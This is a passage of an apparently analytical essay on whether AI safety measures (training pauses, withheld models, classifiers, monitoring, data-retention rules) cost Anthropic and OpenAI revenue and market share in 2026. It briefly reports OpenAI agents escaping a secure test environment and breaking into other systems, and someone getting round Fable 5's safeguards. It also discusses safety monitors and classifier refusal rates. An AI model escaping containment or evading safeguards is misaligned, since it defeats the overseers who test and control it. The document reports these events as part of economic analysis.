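Marginal cost is the cost of serving one more customer. The small firms' combined market share is m, k measures how strongly their supply responds to price, and e measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when prices rise.

Suppose the small firms have 40% of the market, k is 1 and e is 0.5. A rule that adds $9 per customer to the small firms' costs lets the large firm raise its price by $4. If the rule also adds $2 to the large firm's average cost, the large firm gains $2 per customer. If customers can easily do without the product, so that e is 2, the price rises by only $1.50 and the large firm loses 50 cents per customer.

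The second case may better describe US developers if their customers can turn to Chinese models that a US law doesn't cover. Burry's argument has a gap here, because a rule binding only American companies would leave some of the competitors he mentions free to catch up.

Audits also fit the model imperfectly, because their cost is largely fixed. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the traditional theory focuses on variable costs, which grow with output. A fixed cost can stop a new firm from entering, but it does not make an existing rival's next sale more expensive. An audit costing $50 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, and half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. A rule that applied only above a certain size would exempt the start-up until it grew past that size.

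Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, explain why leading firms might use rules to keep newcomers out rather than to hurt established rivals. Established rivals have profits to defend and will spend heavily to defeat a rule, while firms that haven't entered yet have less to lose. They also warn that a rule can benefit consumers and raise an industry's profits at the same time, and they found little evidence that profit-seeking alone explained such legislation. So proof that Anthropic would gain from a law would not show that the law was unnecessary.

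### Why a rule fits the theory better than a delay

A company that delays alone raises only its own costs. In the formula, the small firms' marginal cost does not rise, so the price does not rise either, and the company bears the cost of the delay. Salop and colleagues likewise find that a dominant firm cannot gain from a rise in its own costs alone, because it could already have produced less if that were profitable.

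If only one developer postpones a training run, it can even help its rivals, since buying less compute would lower the price they pay for it. Salop and Scheffman describe the opposite effect, in which a firm can raise its competitors' costs by buying more of a scarce input and driving up its price.

The result changes when several firms slow down together. Salop and colleagues show that in a market where no single firm controls the price, producers can gain from a rule that raises only their own costs, because the rule cuts output much as a secret agreement among them would. Sacks expresses the same concern when he refers to a cartel.

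However, a limit on speed doesn't necessarily favour the leaders. Salop and Scheffman also mention research races as a way to raise rivals' costs, since an efficient leader can force the others to spend heavily to keep up. A speed limit would take away that tactic. If the limit applied only to the most advanced models, trailing firms could also catch up while the leaders waited.

A delay might still benefit a leader if it helps pass a law that binds everyone. Suppose a six-week delay costs $2.3 billion, as in the earlier example, and the law would be worth $10 billion to the company. The delay pays for itself if it raises the chance of the law by more than 23 percentage points. Nobody has estimated what such a law would be worth or how much a delay would raise its chances, and a single company's delay probably doesn't influence Congress that much.

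### Predictions that could be checked

If safety wins business, careful developers should do best among customers for whom failures are expensive, such as banks and hospitals, once models are similar in price and ability. After a serious accident at one developer, its customers should also move to more careful rivals instead of cutting back on AI. Dubach suggests comparing how fast safety practices and capabilities spread, and judges that capabilities were spreading faster up to May 2026. Because companies can copy a promise in a day, such a comparison should count a practice as copied only when a company has carried it out.

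If restraint protects the leaders, they should gain value when a law that binds everyone becomes more likely, and their smaller competitors should lose value. After such a law takes effect, fewer developers should enter the market, and prices should be higher than without it. A leader that delays alone should gain nothing unless the delay makes a law more likely.

Anthropic's share price on 30 November cannot test this, because Amodei announced the training delay and called for new rules in the same essay (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A better test would be a day when Congress unexpectedly advanced or dropped such a law while no developer changed its own plans.

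## What safety measures cost AI firms

The effect of restraint on a firm's market position depends partly on how much time, compute, staff and product quality the firm gives up. Since August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures for some of these losses. Most of the figures are the companies' own and have not been audited.

### Time

Anthropic has delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the initial stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. Customers can still use the company's current models, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The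 delay will therefore last at least six weeks, and a run planned for 1 November and begun on 1 January would be almost nine weeks late.

Anthropic's six-week pause applies only to pretraining. The company can still improve models it has already pretrained by using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks, so outsiders wonder how much the pause sets the company back. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later training stages anyway. Another reader, Jacob Young, replied that an insider would expose the company if it used the announcement as cover for racing ahead.

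An insider could reveal that Anthropic had never planned a November start, but would have little to reveal if the company had picked a convenient time to wait. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could check the delay against the company's earlier schedule if they had access to it.

A six-week delay may also set a firm back further than it used to. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that Anthropic invited to review its internal data and interview its staff, estimated in autumn 2026 that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, Anthropic would now lose about as much progress on those tasks in a six-week delay as it would have lost in a twelve-week delay in late 2025. METR's researchers believed that much of the speed-up came from AI itself.

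Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a much more powerful model to build the next one. If the new model would double the speed of research, that wait sets progress back by a week. A 90-day wait, the longest that Amodei wants Congress to require, would set it back by 45 days, slightly more than the six-week delay. A company that introduced three such models a year would lose 21 days a year to the 14-day wait and up to 135 days to the 90-day wait.

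OpenAI stopped work twice, for shorter periods. In August 2026 it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research systems and tested them for weaknesses. According to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), the company's largest planned training run was still on hold when it described the pause on 18 August, but it continued smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards. The company said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" (quoted in PYMNTS, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*).

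The new safeguards soon failed. OpenAI paused training again in late September, after its agents had escaped from a secure test environment the previous weekend (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). It had resumed by 24 October, according to Mint's *Why OpenAI Is Blocking Its AI From Accessing The Internet*, so the second pause lasted about a month at most. OpenAI also barred frontier models from the internet during training until it has stronger safeguards. If that rule lasts, it could set OpenAI back more than the pause did, because a model that can't visit websites in training may learn to use them less well. Training on realistic copies of websites would reduce this loss.

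If the second pause lasted four weeks, the two add up to about six weeks, the same as Anthropic's minimum. RogerDearnaley, another reader of the LessWrong post, also thought that OpenAI had slowed by about this much. The comparison is rough because the companies stopped different kinds of work. But if each lost about six weeks, their positions relative to each other changed little, and firms that did not pause were the most likely to gain.

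### Compute and staff

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review in September that the company had shifted 5% to 10% of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring, according to a summary of the interview in *Media Monitor* (2026). He also said that OpenAI would not move far off the frontier.

The effect on training depends on what the percentages refer to. If they refer to all of OpenAI's compute, and half of it had gone to training, the shift removes 10% to 20% of training compute, and a run that would have taken 20 weeks takes about 22 to 25. If they refer to training compute alone, the same run takes 21 or 22 weeks. Either way, the shift slows training for as long as it lasts, whereas a pause is temporary.

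OpenAI's new monitoring system explains some of the shift. It covers the company's riskiest work and adds about 20% to the compute that work uses, according to Constantin. If OpenAI can't buy more capacity, the same machines can do about 17% less of the monitored work. The system would use 5% of all OpenAI's compute if the monitored work used 25%, and 10% if it used 50%. Monitoring alone could therefore account for Chen's range, although he said the shift also included other safety work.

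OpenAI says it will not charge customers for the monitoring, so the cost reduces its profit or its research. A rival that doesn't monitor its own agents avoids that cost for now, but most of OpenAI's rivals also use compute for safety, and outsiders can't compare the amounts.

OpenAI has given less detail about staff. In August, a company speaker told the Black Hat security conference that "numerous teams are dropping everything" to detect and prevent further incidents, and that research had slowed (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

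According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the dozens of technical staff Anthropic first moved to safety work will stay on it indefinitely, and more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are joining them. In pay alone, these moves are cheap. If 150 people each cost $1 million a year, the total is $150 million, or about 0.2% of a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter pace.

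The work they leave undone is probably worth much more. Some came from the inference team, which makes models cheaper and faster to run. If a company spends $10 billion a year running its models, a 1% saving is worth $100 million, and a few good engineers might find several such savings. Others came from pretraining, where the company had just postponed its next run, so their absence may have mattered less than usual in those weeks.

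### Safeguards that change the product

Developers have sometimes measured the performance lost to safety measures and then found ways to reduce the loss. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions. People ranked alternative answers, OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained GPT-3 to give answers that would rank highly. Human raters preferred the new model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, but its scores fell on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English.

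OpenAI reduced InstructGPT's losses on tests by mixing in more training on the kind of text GPT-3 had originally learned from, which helped the model keep its old skills. InstructGPT still scored slightly below GPT-3 on some tests, but raters liked its answers as much as they had before this change. The reinforcement learning used less than 2% of the compute that OpenAI had spent on GPT-3's original training, and InstructGPT was a better product for people who wanted it to do what they asked.

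Safety measures can make a model refuse more requests and use more compute. Anthropic uses Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that check conversations for dangerous content, such as help with making chemical weapons. The "constitution" is a written set of rules about what to allow and what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports Anthropic's test of the system on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat service. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

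Nineteen is a small count, and another sample of the same size could plausibly have produced 10 or 28. The extra refusals may also fall unevenly across users. If chemists and security engineers had 1% of the conversations but a quarter of the extra refusals, they would lose almost one conversation in ten, enough to make some of them switch to another model. The sample came from free users and Pro subscribers, so it gives little indication of the effect on large business customers.

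Anthropic has since greatly reduced the compute the safeguard needs. In the production system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a linear probe, a very small classifier, checks every exchange as the model writes. A larger classifier, built from Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model, does a second check. An arrangement like this saves compute because the larger classifier need not run on every exchange. For example, if a full check uses a fifth as much compute as writing the answer, and one exchange in 30 needs it, full checks add less than 1% to the compute used for writing answers.

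The new system's reported compute overhead of 3.5% is relative to the previous generation of classifiers, not to the model alone. This probably means the new system uses 3.5% as much extra compute as the old one. If the old one added 23.7% to the model's compute, as in the 2025 tests, the new one adds about 0.8%. For a company that spends $10 billion a year running its models, the annual cost of the classifiers would fall from about $2.4 billion to about $80 million.

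The new system refuses 0.05% of queries from real users. The drop from 0.38% is smaller than it looks because the earlier figure counts conversations, which often contain several queries. At the new rate, a five-query conversation has about a 0.25% chance of containing a refusal. The researchers reported no loss of protection. Their testers found no universal jailbreak, a single method of getting round the safeguards, that could extract answers to all eight target questions in even half the detail an unprotected model gives.

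Anthropic's researchers ran these tests on their own company's product, but the fall in compute is so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it. OpenAI's 20% for monitoring may also fall, since that system was new in August. New dangers could raise costs again, because each subject a classifier has to cover brings more legitimate questions close to what it blocks.

### Work the firms would have done anyway

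AI firms would have done some of this work anyway out of self-interest. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur. Amodei described that number as representative of what AI tools are uncovering across the industry. If he is right, rivals face similar repair costs. A company that ignored such issues would risk losing its secrets and its customers' data, so little of this work goes beyond what firms would do without safety commitments.

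Anthropic is also replacing software from outside suppliers with versions it writes with Claude. This protects it from attackers who tamper with a supplier's code. Many companies accept that risk because outside software is cheap, so Anthropic is probably spending more on this than they would, though Claude's help reduces the cost.

Alignment work is harder to separate from ordinary product development. Anthropic is improving its pretraining data and the practice tasks it uses for reinforcement learning, which should also make its models more useful, as the InstructGPT results suggest. Anthropic also now assesses major advances in its training methods for safety, and for how easily people can monitor the resulting models, before it uses them. A company that cared only about capability would probably adopt a better method at once, so safety probably accounts for most of the delay these assessments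 cause.

OpenAI's pauses followed break-ins by its own agents, and most companies would stop to repair software that had broken into someone else's systems. Chen blamed the earlier incidents on flawed testing procedures that OpenAI has since dropped. By his account, part of the lost time was the result of an accident. But OpenAI had another reason to slow down in August. On 7 August, internal tests left it unable to rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its own safety framework. Time spent on that concern better fits the definition of a costly commitment, because the company was responding to harm that had not yet happened.

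Anthropic's six-week delay is the most likely to have been one that would not have happened without a safety commitment, since Amodei says the company was not responding to an incident. But if the company needed two of those weeks anyway for security repairs and better data, the commitment added four weeks.

Outsiders can't check that division. The information on Anthropic's staff moves and OpenAI's compute shares comes from executives' statements. METR's researchers are outsiders, but they based their estimate on data and interviews that Anthropic provided.

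### What six weeks is worth

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it put the rise in the best score at about 15 points a year. Six weeks of progress at that rate is

15 × 6/52 ≈ 1.7 points

In September 2026, the two leading models were about two points apart, or roughly seven weeks of progress. If the leading firm lost six weeks and its rival lost none, the lead would shrink to about one week. If the second-place firm lost six weeks instead, the gap would grow to 3.7 points.

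The estimate changes with the assumptions behind it.

| Assumption | Points lost |
|---|---|
| All progress stops for six weeks | 1.7 |
| A third of the time would have gone on the same work anyway | 1.2 |
| Half of all progress comes from work that continues during the delay | 0.9 |
| The delay lasts ten weeks | 2.9 |
| The firm was improving at twice the average rate | 3.5 |

The 1.7-point figure is an upper bound if the delay lasts exactly six weeks and the firm keeps improving its models in the meantime. During Anthropic's delay, reinforcement learning on existing models can continue, which can raise test scores without a new pretraining run. Its researchers can also use the time to improve the methods and data for the next run, so the model they start training in January may be better than the one they would have started in November.

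The same figure is a lower bound if Anthropic isn't satisfied in January and extends the delay, or if progress is now faster than Epoch's average. METR's finding that Anthropic's rate has doubled suggests progress is faster, but it concerns well-specified tasks inside one company and can't simply be converted into points on the index. The last row of the table is therefore an extreme case.

Delaying a model can also slow work on its successor. If the new model would have made research 20% faster, six weeks without it would set research back by about a week. Anthropic could still start the successor on its original date, but with about a week less preparation.

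The 1.7-point figure is also an average, while a company's score rises in jumps when it releases a model. If the next model would add five points but arrives six weeks late, the company is five points below its planned score for those six weeks. It returns to its plan if later models arrive on schedule. If every later model is also six weeks late, the company stays about 1.7 points below its plan on average until it makes up the time.

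## What happened to sales when AI firms held back

A delay weakens a developer's market position only if customers respond to it. At least six times between 2022 and late 2026, safety concerns led Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold models, refuse a customer or make a product harder to buy. Some sales figures are available for each case.

Much of the evidence on market share comes from Ramp, a US company that other businesses use to pay their bills. Its AI Index measures the share of those businesses that pay each AI developer. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) points out that the sample leans heavily towards US companies and that the index does not measure how much each company spends. Ramp publishes some spending figures separately, as does OpenRouter, a platform that passes software developers' requests to many companies' models.

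### The chatbot of 2022

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude but decided not to release it, because it wanted more time for safety testing and worried that a public launch would start a race between developers. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, according to CNA's *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO* (2026).

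Anthropic had nothing on sale before this decision, so there are no earlier sales to compare. Its revenue was $386 million in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*. By then ChatGPT was the best-known AI product in the world, and Anthropic did not pass OpenAI on Ramp's index until April 2026.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude may have been the most expensive of all the cases, because people can get into the habit of using the first company's product in a new consumer market. But an earlier Claude might not have spread as ChatGPT did, and the speed of ChatGPT's growth surprised even OpenAI. Anthropic had also raised only about $700 million by then, and serving millions of free users could have used up much of it.

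### The Pentagon's terms

In early 2026, Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms, and the department labelled it a supply-chain risk. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and Anthropic sued in March. Anthropic also lost private customers when defence contractors dropped Claude to comply with the department's order, according to Investor.bg's *AI гигантът Anthropic е подал тайно документи за IPO в САЩ*, which relays a CNBC report. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "material revenue losses" from these events, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

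Sales to other customers grew by far more than these sales could have fallen. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026. In late February, Claude reached first place among free apps in Apple's US App Store. By April, 34.4% of the companies in Ramp's index paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI.

The refusal probably explains little of that growth. The share of companies paying Anthropic quadrupled over the year to April, so the rise began long before the dispute. The ranking in Apple's chart reflects downloads of a free app, while Anthropic depends heavily on business customers.

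Rapid growth also hides any sales Anthropic lost. If the dispute cost it $1 billion a year in federal and defence sales, that would be about 2% of May's run rate. The run rate had grown by an average of more than $1 billion a week since the start of the year.

### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and offered it only to selected companies so they could strengthen their defences. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* considered this caution justified. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from just over $30 billion at the time to more than $65 billion by the end of July. *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*, by Shetti and Basil for Reuters, reported second-quarter revenue of $11.56 billion, 144% more than in the first quarter.

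Anthropic's run rate grew by more dollars after the company withheld the model than before, but by a smaller percentage. It more than tripled between December and April, then a little more than doubled by the end of July. Percentage growth usually falls as a fast-growing company gets bigger, so this drop is weak evidence that withholding the model hurt sales.

Anthropic still had other models that anyone could buy, and the publicity around Mythos may have helped to sell them. It was also short of computing capacity, and in May it agreed to rent a data centre from its rival SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Mythos Preview was the most expensive major model on the market, and a general release would probably have needed capacity that Anthropic was using for other paying customers. If so, Anthropic lost less money by withholding it than the demand for it would suggest.

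A large loss could still go unnoticed because growth was so strong. If a general release would have raised second-quarter revenue by a tenth, Anthropic gave up about $1.2 billion, and its growth for the quarter would have been 169% instead of 144%. Amodei complained about the model lead that Anthropic lost by waiting, which would affect later sales more than second-quarter sales.

### Eighteen days without Fable

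Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June, with safeguards that sent dangerous requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. Someone apparently found a way round the safeguards soon afterwards. The US government then ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. According to Stratechery, Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* gives the dates of Fable's suspension as 12 June to 1 July.

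Anthropic acted to comply with an order, so this was not a costly safety commitment. The case is still useful because the government chose the timing, whereas a company that delays a model voluntarily can pick a time when the delay would cost it little.

Even so, the figures show no harm from the suspension. Anthropic's run rate rose from $47 billion in May to more than $65 billion at the end of July, and the suspension lasted only 18 days. If Fable would have brought in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, and the run rate was about $50 billion, the suspension cost at most about $250 million, or 2% of the quarter's revenue. The loss was probably smaller, because customers could use Opus instead. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, subscribers would also have had Fable at no extra charge until 22 June, so Anthropic lost little extra income from them for more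 than half of the suspension.

### Astra, late and then ahead

OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra in August to strengthen its safeguards, then released the model on 3 September. The company's revenue run rate had passed $40 billion in July and was $50 billion in September.

Astra soon accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI that Ramp tracks, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable, according to The Standard. During one week in September, OpenRouter's users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years.

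The percentages show that customers will move quickly to a strong model even if it arrives late. They compare single models, though, so they do not show that businesses were spending more with OpenAI than with Anthropic, which also sells Opus. The delay cost OpenAI the revenue it could have earned by selling Astra during that time. If the safety work postponed the launch by a month, and Astra was responsible for the whole $10 billion rise in run rate, OpenAI lost about $830 million.

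Price and competition also help explain Astra's success. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports a fivefold price cut by OpenAI in July. According to thezvi, people disliked three successive versions of Opus. Customers who would not let Anthropic store their data also had a reason to avoid Fable, so Astra may have gained partly from a safety rule at Anthropic.

Competition then seems to have pushed Anthropic towards a release. Days after Amodei called for a slower pace in September, three people told Reuters that the company was considering a new model to counter Astra's momentum. One of them said that Anthropic was still evaluating the model's safety. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 later that month.

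### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI decided at the end of September to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, and its revenue run rate stayed at $50 billion from September to November. This is the only case in which a firm's run rate stopped growing after it held back.

Business spending on AI barely grew in those weeks. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) put the October rise at 1.65%. AI companies charge businesses for much of their use by the token, a small unit of text, and the average token price fell 21% in a month. Together, these figures imply that businesses used nearly 30% more tokens for almost the same money.

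The October figures are mixed on whether withholding the model weakened OpenAI against Anthropic, its main rival. Spending on OpenAI's tokens rose 2.1%, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic's, but the share of companies paying OpenAI was flat at 40.6% while Anthropic's share rose 1.1 percentage points to 44.8%. One month of figures can't rule out a loss, and OpenAI was still selling the original Astra, which may have been good enough for most customers.

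SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, gained more than either. The share of companies paying it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. Some of the new customers may have wanted the model that OpenAI had withheld, though Ramp attributes the gain to SpaceXAI's coding tools and a popular AI agent.

### Fable's data rule and Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, and one suspected cause was a safety measure. Revenue grew by 47%, after 132% in the first quarter and 144% in the second. The increase in dollars also fell, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

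In June Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from its Mythos and Fable models for at least 30 days. The new rule overrode its agreements with many banks, hospitals and law firms to store none of their data. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company wanted the data to detect and prevent new kinds of cyberattack and said it would not train models on it. Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

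OpenAI let eligible customers use its best models without storing their data, and Anthropic soon relaxed its own 30-day retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported on 2 September that the company was backing away after complaints from business customers, though the change did not reach them until late November. Under the new system, data must still be kept for 30 days, but customers can keep it in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software periodically scans the data for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds any, Anthropic receives only an alert, while the customer sees the details and decides what to do.

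Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Customers of that size could have delayed large purchases while they waited.

This case fits the race argument most closely. Anthropic adopted a safety measure alone, its main rival declined to copy it, customers objected, and Anthropic weakened the measure within months. But Anthropic may also have found a less costly way to get most of the same protection, as it did with its classifiers. Outsiders can't yet judge which description is better, because that depends on how much safety Anthropic lost by giving up direct access to the data.

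The rule's effect on revenue is much less certain. Anthropic told customers who objected that they could keep using older Claude models under their existing agreements, so it lost revenue only from those who moved to a rival or spent less. By September, existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). More than 11,900 customers had spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from just over 950. However, a loss that began in the summer would barely show in twelve-month figures.

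The timing of the slowdown suggests that other causes mattered more than the June rule. A run rate of $65 billion at the end of July is about $5.4 billion a month. If July brought in that much, August and September averaged about $5.8 billion each, so growth almost stopped after July. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article, reports a similar pattern in overall business spending on AI, which rose 42% in July but only 1.5% over August and September. If the June rule had been the main cause, Anthropic's growth should have slowed in July, though some customers may have stayed until Astra gave them a better alternative.

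Falling prices are part of the explanation. According to the same summary, Anthropic blamed price cuts for about $600 million of lost revenue growth. Adding that back would raise the quarter's growth only from 47% to 52%. Customers had also begun to limit their spending. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), an AI consultant said one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month.

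A few large customers can also change a firm's total sales for reasons unrelated to safety. Ramp estimates that 1% of businesses account for 80% of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta was among Anthropic's largest customers, and The Standard reports that Meta was planning to use Claude less as it developed its own models.

thezvi thinks that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter compared with OpenAI, and lists the retention rule among several causes, along with Astra, the unpopular Opus models and a possible seasonal dip. But OpenAI's revenue also grew by about half that quarter, to $10 billion. The two companies grew at similar rates, and Anthropic added about $2 billion more than OpenAI did. If the retention rule drove many customers to OpenAI, other gains at Anthropic must have made up for most of the loss.

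### Google after Gemini 4 Neon

Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November, while Anthropic was delaying its next training run and OpenAI was withholding a model. A rise in Google's share would be the clearest sign so far that customers are moving to a developer that did not hold back. The OpenRouter figure suggests such a rise, but it covers a single day, and developers often try a new model on release day and then return to their usual one. Ramp's October data predate the launch and give no share for Google.

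Even a lasting gain in November would not be a result of Anthropic's delay, which can't affect sales until its next model is late.

The table compares the cases. All figures are for the whole company, so they include sales that the decision could not have affected.

| Case | What the firm held back | Before | After | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2022 | Its first chatbot, until March 2023 | No sales | Revenue of $386 million in 2024 | An unknown company might have sold little |
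| Pentagon terms, February 2026 | Two military uses | Run rate of about $9 billion (December) | $47 billion (May) | Business demand was already rising |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General release | Run rate over $30 billion (April) | Over $65 billion (end of July) | Other models were selling well |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Nothing by choice; a government order | Run rate of $47 billion (May) | Over $65 billion (end of July) | Customers could use Opus |
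| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Work on the model, before its release | Run rate over $40 billion (July) | $50 billion (September) | A strong model and lower prices |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Public release | Run rate of $50 billion (September) | $50 billion (November) | Business spending stalled; weak reception of GPT-6.2 |
| Fable data rule, June 2026 | The option to store no data | Quarterly growth of 144% | 47% | Price cuts, Astra and a general stall |
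| Gemini 4 Neon, November 2026 | Nothing | No comparable share | A one-day reading | Curiosity about a new model |

The Pentagon, Mythos Preview and Fable 5 rows all include the same rise in Anthropic's run rate that year, so together they are little more than one observation of a company that grew quickly while it held back.

### How long a lost lead lasts

The loss from a delay depends on how long rivals keep the customers they gain. Technical leads seem to have become shorter. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic first claimed to have beaten it a year later, with Claude 3 Opus. In 2026, Astra came out on 3 September, and Anthropic responded with Opus 5.5 that month. By late October, thezvi considered Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available, at least until GPT-6.2 appeared. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, according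 to Yeni Şafak.

Anthropic kept its sales lead over OpenAI on OpenRouter for more than two and a half years, although OpenRouter makes switching easy. On Ramp's index, Anthropic's lead grew from 2.1 percentage points in April to 4.2 in October. During those six months, it lost Fable for 18 days, imposed an unpopular data rule and faced a strong new competitor.

Large companies are slow to replace a supplier, but many can move their spending without replacing one. In October 44.8% of the companies in Ramp's index paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, yet only 56.8% paid any AI developer. At least 28.6%, or half of those that bought AI, must therefore have paid both. A customer with two suppliers can send most of its work to whichever has the better model that month and still count as a customer of the other. A developer that holds back could therefore lose spending well before it loses many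 customers on the index.

Revenue also depends on new models. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. A firm that releases a model late therefore loses revenue, because sales of its older models fall quickly, but its next release gives it another chance to win sales.

Suppose Anthropic fell behind for six months and customers moved a tenth of their spending to rivals. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would lose about $3.4 billion in sales. If all that spending returned when Anthropic released its next model, the losses would stop. If half of it stayed with rivals, Anthropic would keep losing about $1.7 billion every six months.

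AI firms' leads over rivals may start to last longer. thezvi reports that Anthropic's business plan depends on "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems improve their successors, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails to do this. If closing the loop let an early leader stay ahead permanently, sales up to 2026 would be a poor guide to the future, because rivals could still catch up during that period.

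### Safety grades and growth

Another way to test for a link is to see whether more careful developers grow faster. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, graded nine companies on safety. Seven outside reviewers scored 37 indicators using public documents, research, press reports and the companies' survey answers. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Meta came fourth. xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek failed.

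At the top of the ranking, safety and growth seem to go together. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times its level a year earlier. Its share on Ramp's index rose 10.4 percentage points between April and October, and OpenAI's rose 8.3 points.

xAI breaks the pattern. It fell from fourth place to seventh in the safety ranking, and a few months later Ramp described SpaceXAI, the business it belongs to, as the fastest-growing software company in its data. Its share of companies rose by more than half in October alone. Fast growth from a small base is easier than fast growth from a large one, so this does not show that carelessness helped. But it means that the order of the safety grades does not match the order of growth.

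The grades are also a poor measure of costly commitments. Companies earn credit for published policies, which may cost little, and four of the nine companies did not answer the survey. Mistral objected that the method penalises open models, whose users set their own safety controls. Several reviewers were known for their concern about advanced AI, so they may have given more credit to companies that share it. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause near dangerous thresholds. Three of these four had the best grades, so a high grade did not mean a company was accepting greater costs than before.

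### Why so few firms cannot show cause

Even a perfect match between safety and growth rankings would prove little with so few companies. Four firms can be ranked in 24 orders, so the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24. With three firms, they would match one time in six.

Growth also varies too much from quarter to quarter to reveal a small loss. Anthropic's three quarterly growth rates in 2026 typically differ from their average by about 53 percentage points (their standard deviation). To detect a loss of five percentage points reliably amid such swings, a researcher would need well over a thousand company-quarters with restraint and as many without, but the five leading US developers produce only 20 a year.

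Simply comparing the sales of firms that held back models with the sales of firms that did not makes restraint look more profitable than it is, and more data would not remove this bias. Companies withhold models because the models are unusually capable. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was so good at exploiting security flaws, and OpenAI slowed down over Astra because it could not rule out a critical cyber risk. Firms that hold back therefore tend to have strong technology, which would have sold well anyway.

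The data rule is a better test because it affected some customers much more than others. A researcher with payment records could compare companies that had agreements with Anthropic to store no data with similar companies that did not. If Anthropic's share of spending fell more among companies with the agreements after June, the rule probably caused the difference. General price cuts, the launch of Astra and the summer stall would have affected both groups, though Astra might have appealed more to companies with the agreements because OpenAI could offer it without storing data. The test would measure the effect of only one rule, but it would not depend on comparing a handful of developers.

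### Rich firms can afford more safety

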